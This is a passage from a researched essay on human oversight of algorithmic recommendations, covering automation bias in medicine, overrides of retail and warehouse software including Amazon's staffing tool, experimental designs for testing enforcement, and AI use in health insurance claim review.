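|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If full review in the invented operation caught only 45 per cent of errors, the ranked review would find about 32 errors and the random review about 16, fewer than the 20 assumed for hurried review.

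The experiment is a limited guide to practice. It compared mammograms with correct and incorrect suggestions, but nobody read the same images unaided, so it does not show how many errors the suggestions caused. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the system was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. He also describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy about equally in both cases, so part of what we call automation bias may be an ordinary tendency to take advice.

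A tool can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers of screening mammograms judged 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the tool, and eye-tracking cameras showed that they looked at these images slightly less when using it. But on healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with it.

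The experiment had ten readers and a test set deliberately full of the tool's errors, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Still, it suggests that if reviewers also glanced through the 9,000 unflagged cases in the invented operation, they might find fewer errors than managers expect, because people may look less closely where the software has marked nothing. Lowering the threshold would make the software miss less, but reviewing would take longer. In the experiment, readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no marks and 34 seconds over cases with four or more.

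### Rare errors and loss of skill

In Dratsch's test set, 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong. Errors in a working system are usually rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Naito applies this to AI, arguing that as a model becomes more accurate, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of the remaining errors.

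Finding each error also takes longer as the system becomes more accurate. If a full review takes 12 minutes and catches 80 per cent of wrong flags, finding one error takes 12 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80) = 150 minutes when 10 per cent of flags are wrong. When 1 per cent are wrong, it takes 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, even if reviewers still catch 80 per cent of them. A reviewer could then work for three days without catching anything, and a manager could not tell from the output whether the reviewer was being careful or pressing "accept" without checking.

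Reviewers might also get worse at the underlying task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. They compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after, when it was on some days and off others. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

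A six-point fall would be serious if the software caused it, but the patients examined afterwards were somewhat younger and more often men. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably differed in other ways. She also points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination did not change.

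The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with the software on, down from 28.4 per cent before they had it. The doctors may have lost skill, with the software making up only half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

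*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline. The study analysed 4,712 patients at one centre over three years, with the software in half of the examination rooms. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the software was introduced improved in the rooms without it, and weaker doctors showed no significant change. This was not a randomised trial either, but three years is long enough for a steady loss of skill to show.

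Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is thin and conflicting. Researchers could look for it in both studies only because some examinations still took place without the software. A hospital that always leaves its software on has no unaided results to compare, and would probably discover a loss only when the system failed. Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided performance, but says the idea still needs testing.

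### Whether a person and a model do better together

Many oversight rules are based on the assumption that a person and a model together will outperform either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision rather than creating something, such as a text.

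Combining people with the AI also tended to bring a gain where people did better alone, and a loss where the AI did. This is probably because someone who is worse at the task is also worse at recognising when the AI is wrong. The hurried reviewers, for example, remove 20 errors and introduce 27, which reduces the number of correct flags from 900 to 893.

A randomised trial that Sánchez describes fits this pattern. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and their median score was 76 per cent with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference well within chance. The model scored 92 per cent on its own. A better model would not by itself solve the problem, because the doctors with GPT-4 already had advice better than their own judgement and did not gain measurably from it. Newer models and better-designed software might still help doctors more.

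Given these results, a deployer cannot cite a reviewer's presence as evidence of accuracy. That does not mean the deployer should remove the reviewer wherever the model is more accurate on average. The experiments measured performance on a task, and a reviewer may be there for other reasons, such as hearing a patient's objection or noticing that the model was not built for the case.

### Green's argument and nominal review

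In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green built a broader criticism on findings like these. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that many made human oversight a condition for using algorithms in important decisions. He argued that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, because they accept wrong outputs and override right ones, and remedies such as training do not consistently help. In his view, requirements that do not work do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and by shifting blame for their failures from agencies and vendors to front-line operators.

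Green would instead put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies operators did identify automated systems' errors, and researchers have learned something about what helps them do so. They argue that for oversight to work, the reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the case and the system, enough self-control to stay attentive and act, and the intention to reduce the risk.

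The shift supervisor in the invented warehouse can refuse a transfer, but he does not know about the shoulder injury, cannot find out in two minutes, and has his own reasons for wanting the parcels on the lorry. The junior doctor is better placed because he wants the patient to recover and could learn about the steroids by asking her, but he has three wards to cover. The records show both reviews as approvals, although the doctor's could have been substantive and the supervisor's was almost bound to be nominal.

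Sterz and colleagues also argue that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. So a deployer who gives a reviewer no way to learn the relevant facts cannot fairly pass responsibility to that reviewer, and should answer for the design of the job instead. Rules and research papers often do not specify that design. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers regularly call for human oversight without stating who should review, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

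Another objection to Green is that nominal review does no harm if the model makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito answers that when errors are severe, the number of failures matters as well as the rate, and volume can grow faster than the error rate falls. If the share of wrong flags halves to 5 per cent while the number of flags triples, the hypothetical operation produces 150 wrong flags a day instead of 100. The objection also supports using the model but gives no reason to keep the review. A deployer who accepts it could drop the reviewer, say that the software decides, and answer for the error rate.

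These replies don't undermine Green's demand for evidence, since Sterz and colleagues also want to know whether a given arrangement works. His proposal for public scrutiny is harder to apply to private companies. A government agency owes the public a justification, but a warehouse company could do the same study of its supervisors without showing anyone the results.

### Changing how reviewers work

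One remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think first in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment about food choices with 199 participants. Participants relied less on wrong recommendations with these designs than when the software simply showed its advice with an explanation, but they also liked the designs less. They were not professionals and had no queue to clear, so the result is encouraging but limited evidence that the designs would work in a hospital or a warehouse.

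A reviewer who must reach a conclusion unaided needs the full 12 minutes, or more if that conclusion differs from the model's, so this remedy suits the 350 flags that get a full review. If reviewers had to do the same for all 1,000 flags, at 4.2 minutes each, they would probably make hasty first judgements and then accept the model's answers as before.

Explanations are quicker to read, which is partly why they are popular, but the evidence that they help is poor. Naito notes that they have often failed to reduce automation bias, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between experiments that showed explanations and those that did not. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction, and different methods can explain the same output in contradictory ways. A persuasive explanation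 may raise trust without helping the reader tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would have failed in the two invented cases. The doctor would have learned that the fast pulse and the white-cell count had raised the patient's score, and the supervisor would have learned that the worker scanned quickly. Both statements are true, but they omit the steroids and the shoulder because the model had no data on them. A list of the data the model lacks ("no family doctor's prescriptions", "no injury records") might do more good. Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when the user can check it easily, as a radiologist can by looking at the marked spot, but he calls this an untested hypothesis.

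Training reviewers to be sceptical may not stop flawed advice from misleading them. A trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, first published as the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in its advice on three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and that those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

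### Changing what reaches them

The other remedies limit the work that reaches reviewers. Naito argues for this approach because if the work of reviewing grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years, whereas slowing the growth brings a lasting benefit. Naito proposes that institutions score submissions by countable features, such as length, and cap the total they admit for review. In a simulation, this design delayed overload by a median of three years more than extra reviewing capacity alone, but the inputs were assumed ranges, not data from any institution. The design is also meant for places where anyone can submit, such as patent offices and courts. Naito expressly excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because a hospital controls its own caseload.

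In hospitals and warehouses, the deployer can limit inflow more simply by raising the threshold. Suppose the managers of the invented operation raise it until the model flags only 350 cases, and that 85 of the 100 wrong flags were among the 650 that disappear. Reviewers who check all 350 remaining flags then catch 12 of the 15 errors left and miss three. But 565 correct flags have disappeared as well. If they were sepsis alerts, 565 ill patients a day would go without one, which no hospital could accept. If they were transfers of warehouse staff, some parcels would be late, and a company might well prefer that to moving the wrong people.

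If the flags are too valuable to drop, the deployer can keep them and review the doubtful ones more closely. The best evidence for this approach comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI scored each mammogram for risk. The score determined whether one radiologist or two read the mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

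The radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to Sánchez's summary of an earlier analysis. Because the reduced reading could still have missed other cancers, the final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, counted 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, and the confidence interval excludes one that large. Lund University announced 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but a difference of that size could easily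 be chance. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

This trial is much stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments on automation bias because it was large and randomised, and it followed real patients for two years. It suggests that any bias the software introduced did not outweigh its benefits. However, the trial used one AI system in one country, did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm, and cannot separate the effect of redistributing the reading from the effect of the marks on the images.

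A warehouse could copy the arrangement by approving transfers to light work after a glance and sending those that involve heavy lifting, or a worker recently back from sick leave, to someone with time to ask about them. Whether this would work there is an open question. The Swedish researchers could find missed cancers because patients fall ill and doctors record the diagnosis. A warehouse company would have to follow up the workers whose transfers got only a glance, and it might not want to find out what happened to them.

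One way to choose cases for human review is conformal prediction, which Sterz and colleagues describe. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, the software decides. If it holds several, a person chooses among them. In experiments on certain tasks, people decided more accurately when they could choose only from the set. A cruder method is to review the cases closest to the threshold first. The hip patient, with a score of 0.62 against a threshold of 0.60, would have been near the top of the list, and a reviewer with 12 minutes could have asked about her tablets.

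Both methods rely on the model's uncertainty, so they miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Another patient on the same steroids, with a higher fever and a score of 0.85, would rank far down the list, even though the missing link to family doctors would be just as much the cause of the error. The managers could reserve 50 of the 350 full reviews for flags drawn at random from the rest. They would catch somewhat fewer errors that day, but those 50 reviews would give them a chance to notice that patients on steroids keep turning up among the wrong flags.

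## Overriding recommendations in warehouses and retail

A reviewer who notices a wrong flag still has to override it, and the override helps only if the reviewer's own choice is better. Suppose the shift supervisor in the invented warehouse refuses to move a worker to packing. He may have heard about the worker's shoulder injury, which is missing from the software's data. Or he may want to keep a fast worker in his own area, avoid the trouble of moving people, or staff the shelves as he always has. The record looks the same in each case. To reduce bad refusals without losing good ones, a company has to find out why people refuse, and several retailers have let researchers study this in live operations.

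### Packers who choose a bigger box

In the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, packers get instructions from an algorithm designed to minimise wasted space. The instructions cover which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, typically by using a larger box.

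The researchers distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm does not take into account, such as that a bottle needs padding, and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker cannot or does not want to follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because seven items fit the box only at particular angles. Overall, the deviations made packing slower.

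Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages the packers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of trying to make the packers comply. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. The experiment ran for two weeks in 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to a summary by the same team (Van Mieghem and colleagues, Kellogg School of Management). The share of targeted packages that packers moved to a larger box fell from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent according to that summary, or from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent according to the paper's abstract. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5 per cent.

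The time saved is more informative than the fall in departures, because some of that fall follows from the redesign itself. Packers have less reason to take a bigger box if the software already prescribes a roomier one. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the new algorithm received easier orders. But packers could depart from either algorithm, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if Alibaba had forbidden departures. It also does not show how many departures were improvements.

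### Habit and workload at Zara

At the fashion retailer Zara, one manager in each country, with a small committee, decides the markdowns for end-of-season sales, usually every week for ten to twelve weeks. In a 2008 pilot, software that recommends these prices raised revenue by almost 6 per cent, but when Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) investigates why, using data from seven sales campaigns.

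Before the software arrived, managers looked mainly at how long the stock would last, and merged price categories so they had fewer prices to set. They kept both habits afterwards. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week the stock would last was associated with a 2.3 per cent higher probability of departing from the recommended price, and with departures 10.8 per cent larger. Each extra price to set was associated with a 6.8 per cent higher probability of departing, and with departures 22.6 per cent larger.

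Franchise managers, by contrast, tended if anything to follow the software slightly more when they had more prices to set. A busy operator may therefore accept recommendations without much thought or fall back on an old rule of thumb, so a deployer cannot tell from the override rate alone whether operators are thinking about their decisions.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the departures to status quo bias, an attachment to the old way of working, rather than to a conflict between the software's goal and the managers' incentives. Zara tried to weaken the habit by changing what managers saw on screen. It first displayed the revenue figure the software was designed to maximise, which had no significant effect on adherence. It later added a reference point to help managers judge whether the figure was good. With both changes in place, adherence among franchises rose by 9.5 percentage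 points from 46.4 per cent, and revenue also improved. Zara did not assign these changes at random, so the evidence is weaker than Alibaba's, but it suggests that a company can reduce habitual overrides without prohibiting any.

Zara had deliberately let its managers override the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca give two examples of what can go wrong when nobody supervises pricing software. One algorithm that tracked competitors' prices helped push the price of a textbook to $23 million. In another case, thousands of products went on sale for a penny each, costing some small firms up to £100,000. Almost anyone allowed to override those prices would have improved them, even someone with poor judgement about ordinary markdowns.

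### When overriding pays

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how overrides affected profit at a car parts retailer. Its merchants, the employees who manage the product range, could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average, lowering it for mature and declining products but raising it for products whose sales were still growing.

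The amount of sales history may explain the difference. A retailer that has sold the same brake pad for ten years has plenty of data, and a merchant's hunch adds little. A part for a recent car has a short history, and a merchant may know things about demand that have not yet shown up in the sales. If that is right, a retailer that banned all overrides because of the average loss would give up a gain on its newer products. It could allow overrides only for products in the growth stage, and check from time to time that they still help.

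*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used. On average, their adjustments raised profitability by 4.92 per cent compared with leaving everything to the software.

One possible reason is that these merchants supplied what they knew about demand while the algorithm still decided what to stock. Someone who overrides the final decision has to do both jobs. This explanation fits the distinction between information and complexity deviations, but it is a guess, because the two experiments may have differed in other ways, such as their tools and products. Kesavan and colleagues explain the variation in their results by the merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability, using the product's margin, its life-cycle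 stage and the size of its supplier. Motivation, opportunity and ability are close to the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight.

The later experiment also supports an old warning from forecasting research that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily bring more profit. Ordering ten too many cheap bulbs and ten too few expensive alternators are forecasting errors of the same size, but the second could cost far more. A merchant who makes the bulb forecast slightly worse and the alternator forecast slightly better may earn the company money without appearing more accurate. A company that judges overrides by accuracy alone may therefore stop some that are profitable.

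### Amazon's staffing software

Amazon is testing software much like that in the invented warehouse. Business Insider described it in June and July 2026, using internal documents and Slack messages. The program, Full Facility Load Balancing, uses parcel volumes, forecasts and other data to recommend moving workers between parts of a warehouse. It recalculates about every three minutes, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish account of the June report. Amazon's internal analyses projected that large-scale use would save nearly seven million working hours and $193 million a year. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that Amazon calls those figures inaccurate and says they came from hypothetical models.

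The July report concerned the managers who were supposed to act on the recommendations. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, reports that some managers ignored the recommendations and others asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls. Amazon staff acknowledged in internal documents that some warehouses scheduled more people than the plan allowed, exploited loopholes, or "hid" hours by editing time records. Soon after Amazon first tested making the recommendations binding, one manager asked for enforcement to be switched off at once and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to disable it temporarily.

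Several of the managers' complaints concerned information the software lacked. They wrote that it recommended cutting staff after brief dips in volume, which could reverse within minutes, according to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*. They said it also took people away from urgent work and left some unable to accept new tasks while different systems synchronised. One manager asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy colleague was much better at chasing parcels than a small woman of 67.

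Some managers objected for reasons that are harder to defend, such as wanting to keep more people in their own area to protect its productivity. This may improve a manager's own figures while another area falls behind, and the manager can describe it to superiors as local knowledge. Slack messages record managers' objections but don't show how often they were right.

Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were necessary but not enough on their own, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. They planned to track more closely when managers departed from recommendations and to limit how far they could do so. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

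According to IT之家, an Amazon spokesperson rejected the premise of the report. The company said it was testing the technology at a small number of American sites, where managers still made the final staffing decisions and the software only gave them better information. It added that the quotations came partly from an early planning document and partly from a handful of managers in a feedback channel, and did not describe the current system. Both accounts could be true, since a company can let managers decide during a pilot while planning to limit their discretion later.

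BloombergQuint reported that in spring 2019 Amazon told managers at its BFI4 warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, a program that updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could step in if something went wrong, but were mostly told to leave the program alone. The head of the shipping department recalled the early message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He thought his team would have done better than the software. The approach gave the company a clear view of AutoFlow's mistakes, though warehouse staff had to work through them.

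### The outcome nobody sees

Amazon's planners also argued that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. When a manager overrides a recommendation, the company sees the result of the manager's choice but not what the recommendation would have produced.

Suppose a warehouse's software recommends 1,000 transfers in a month. Supervisors accept 800, and the lorry leaves late in 40 of those cases (5 per cent). They override the other 200, and the lorry leaves late in 24 of those (12 per cent). These rates alone don't show whether overriding caused delays, because supervisors may override mostly on difficult shifts, when delays are likely whatever they do. The overrides prevented 16 delays if following the software in those 200 cases would have made 40 lorries late, but caused 16 if it would have made only 8 late. The warehouse's records would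 be identical in both situations.

A warehouse can measure some of the software's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. If the software forecasts that 4,000 parcels will arrive between two and three o'clock, someone can count them, because the supervisor's staffing decision does not change what customers ordered. Amazon's argument applies to recommendations to move a worker, because their value depends on what happens after the move.

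Even there, universal enforcement would replace one missing outcome with another.

| Policy | Result of following the software | Result of the manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Managers may always override | Seen only where they agree with it | Seen |
| Software always enforced | Seen | Not seen where they disagree |
| Software enforced in a random share of disputed cases | Seen for that share | Seen for the rest |

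Under full enforcement, Amazon would learn how its warehouses perform when they follow the software, but not whether managers would have done better. It could compare the results with those from before enforcement, but the season, the volume of parcels and the software itself would probably have changed. The middle row therefore lacks the comparison Amazon would need to show that managers' discretion does harm.

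### Randomising a small share of cases

A company could run an experiment to test whether supervisors' overrides lead to better results than the software's recommendations. The supervisor would first decide whether to accept or override each recommendation, and give a reason. If he thought a transfer unsafe, he could block it, and that case would stay out of the experiment. A computer would then pick one in ten of the remaining overrides at random and apply the software's recommendation instead. Because the selection is random, these cases should be about as difficult as the other overrides, so the company can compare the results directly.

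With 200 overrides a month, one warehouse would get only 20 enforced cases, too few to learn from. Twenty similar warehouses would get 400 in a month. Suppose the supervisors are right, and following the software in disputed cases makes 20 per cent of lorries late instead of 12. The company would then expect about 80 late lorries among the 400 enforced cases, compared with 48 if the supervisors' decisions had stood. Chance would typically move the 80 by about eight either way, so the difference would be clear. The experiment would make about 32 extra lorries late, whereas enforcing all 4,000 disputed recommendations would make about 320 extra lorries late.

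Staffing is harder to randomise than packing. The choice of box for one parcel has little effect on the next parcel, but moving a worker changes the staffing at two stations and may change what the software recommends three minutes later. If the company enforced one transfer and let the supervisor refuse the next, the effects of the two decisions would be mixed. Randomising whole shifts would work better. The company would enforce all recommended transfers except unsafe ones on some shifts, and let supervisors override the software on the others. This would compare two ways of running a warehouse, which is the choice Amazon's planners were debating, but it would take longer because a warehouse has far fewer shifts than transfers.

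Managers could also distort the experiment by editing time records to keep extra people. The company would then record fewer hours than the staff worked, and the software would look more efficient than it is. Managers might also exempt every transfer they dislike by labeling it unsafe. An independent check on a sample of these exemptions would help, but the results would still not cover the exempted cases, and a supervisor's knowledge might matter most in some of them.

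In Alibaba's experiment, Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to one of two algorithms, which shows that random assignment is practical in a busy warehouse. They did not overrule packers at random, so testing enforcement this way is still a proposal, but the method is well established. Random enforcement would also answer Amazon's claim, because the company has to enforce only some recommendations to learn what they are worth.

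### What profit and speed leave out

Even a well-designed experiment can compare only the outcomes someone chose to measure. Sun and colleagues reported packing time and box changes, Zara's researchers looked at adherence and revenue, and the car-parts experiments measured profit. Amazon's projection of $193 million over seven million hours works out to about $28 an hour, so the estimate seems to consist mainly of labour costs. None of these figures measures how the work affected the workers.

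Better staffing may mean a heavier workload for warehouse workers. According to Dagens PS, Amazon's analysts found that warehouses lose a lot of working time when people at stations temporarily have nothing to do, and the new software should reduce this. For someone lifting parcels, these pauses may be the only rest between breaks. An investigation by the United States Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and labour, found that Amazon already sets a time for each task, limits how long workers may be inactive, and disciplines those who move too slowly. Software that fills the remaining gaps could make the day more tiring even if nobody raises a target.

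In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 Amazon warehouse workers and observed workers' online communities over two years. They found differences between the labour the tracking system recorded and the labour people put in, which someone had to step in to resolve. Workers also used "tricks" to cope with the system. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they give managers reason to doubt that tracking data records all the effort in a shift.

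Injuries are easier to define than effort, but they are so rare that a trial large enough to detect late lorries could easily miss serious harm to workers. Suppose a warehouse has five injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, or five per 200,000 hours worked. An eight-hour shift of 100 people would then average 0.02 injuries. In 120 enforced shifts, the company would expect two or three injuries and could not tell if enforcement had raised the rate by a quarter. It would need about 5,000 enforced shifts to expect 100 injuries. The count would typically vary by about ten by chance, so a rise of 25 would begin to stand out.

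The company could watch for earlier signs, such as how often the software moves the same person, how many hours each worker spends lifting, and how many people report pain. It could also forbid certain transfers. If the personnel office had marked which workers must not do heavy lifting, without giving the medical reason, the software would not have recommended moving the man with the injured shoulder. Nobody needs an experiment to justify that rule, and it would not depend on a supervisor remembering his injury on a busy afternoon.

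### When overriding is discouraged or blocked

A supervisor who is free to refuse a transfer, and has the time and information to judge it, can fairly be asked to explain his choice. If the company blocks refusals, the managers who turned on enforcement are making the decision, and the supervisor's name on the transfer should be taken to show only that he was on duty. Those managers should answer for the results, including in cases where a supervisor could see that the software was wrong.

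Accountability is harder to assign when a company permits overrides but discourages them. Amazon says its managers make the final staffing decisions, yet according to IT之家 its success measures for 2026 included reducing the number of manual interventions. A manager under such a target may accept a transfer he thinks is wrong because refusing it will count against him. The record will then show his approval but not the pressure behind it. The same problem arises when insurers set targets for staff to stay close to an algorithm's prediction, as some do. When a manager's decision is reviewed, whoever set the target should have to justify it too. A better target would be based on the results of overrides, which the company can learn only by testing some of them.

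Strict enforcement could also lead managers to hide their overrides. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes managers using loopholes to add staff hours even while Amazon lacked firm controls on overrides, and managers who cannot refuse openly would have more reason to do so. When a manager openly refuses a transfer, the company can ask why, and his answer may help engineers improve the software. If he edits a time record instead, nobody can ask him to explain the override, and the altered hours may go into the data for the next staffing plan.

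Enforcement would change whom the worker with the injured shoulder has to complain about. Under the old arrangement, that would be the supervisor who approved the transfer. With enforcement, the supervisor could truthfully say that he had objected and could not stop it. The worker would then need access to the operations managers who chose the rule, and any right to an explanation would help him little if the company sent him back to the supervisor.

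## Algorithms in health insurance claim review

Patients and their lawyers suspect that the nurses and doctors who review cases for American health insurers have less say than the records indicate, like a warehouse supervisor who may refuse transfers but has a target of refusing very few. An algorithm may recommend that the insurer stop paying for a patient's nursing home, a decision the law often requires a clinician to make.

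Utilization review is how an insurer decides whether to pay for a service that a patient's doctor has recommended. In prior authorization, the doctor asks for approval before treatment. In concurrent review, the insurer checks periodically during treatment whether the patient still needs a service, such as a bed in a rehabilitation unit. Insurers also review claims after treatment. A refusal then leaves someone with a bill, while a refusal before or during treatment can mean that the patient goes without care.

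### Where models enter

Approving clear cases is the least controversial use of algorithms in claim review. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its insurers approved more than 93 per cent of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. Software that approves obviously allowable requests can spare patients a wait and leave reviewers more time for the rest. If it approves a request wrongly, the insurer loses money, but no patient is denied treatment.

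Other uses put more of the risk on the patient. A model can predict how long someone will need care, which gives the insurer a date to start asking whether the care is still needed. It can summarise a long medical file for the reviewer, who may then never see what the summary left out. It can also recommend that the insurer deny the claim.

A 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the association of state regulators, found that 84 per cent of 93 large health insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 per cent used it for prior authorization, 44 per cent for deciding claims and 56 per cent for utilization management in a broad sense. These percentages count insurers rather than decisions, so they show that the tools are common but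 not how often they contribute to a denial. An insurer that lets software approve routine scans and one whose software drafts refusals would both count as using AI for prior authorization.

### Why a required reviewer may add little

Many plans must have a medical professional review every denial. Mello and colleagues worry that this safeguard is "toothless", because reviewers may lack the time, the expertise and the incentive to disagree with the software. An insurer that wants to cut costs may press reviewers to follow the software closely.

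The summaries are a less obvious problem. Radiologists in the mammography experiment who received a wrong suggestion could still check the image, but a reviewer who reads a software-prepared summary with a proposed denial attached has only the evidence the software selected. Even the full file may lack detail, because insurers cannot open a patient's hospital record directly and depend on material that non-clinical staff at the doctor's office often compile.

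Some facts are missing from the file. Stanford Health Policy notes that tools for judging when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on the help available at home. Two women with the same fracture and the same progress in physiotherapy would get the same prediction, even if one lives with her daughter and the other alone up two flights of stairs. The reviewer would have to telephone someone to learn about their living arrangements.

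Mello and colleagues also describe how errors can become permanent. A model trained on an insurer's past decisions treats old denials as correct. If a tool keeps training on the outputs users accept, a reviewer who accepts a wrong output also trains the tool to repeat it.

These concerns are based more on reasoning than on measured effects. Mello and colleagues drew on existing research and on their own ethical assessments of tools at Stanford Health Care, where staff use AI to prepare requests to insurers, not to review them. They say there is little concrete evidence on how well the tools work. Mello partly blames insurers for this, because they complain of unfair criticism but have not released data that could counter it.

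Their remedy is stricter than requiring a signature. Insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the harder ones without an AI-generated summary or recommendation to deny. The proposal openly accepts that this would give up much of the time the software saves.

### nH Predict and the Lokken case

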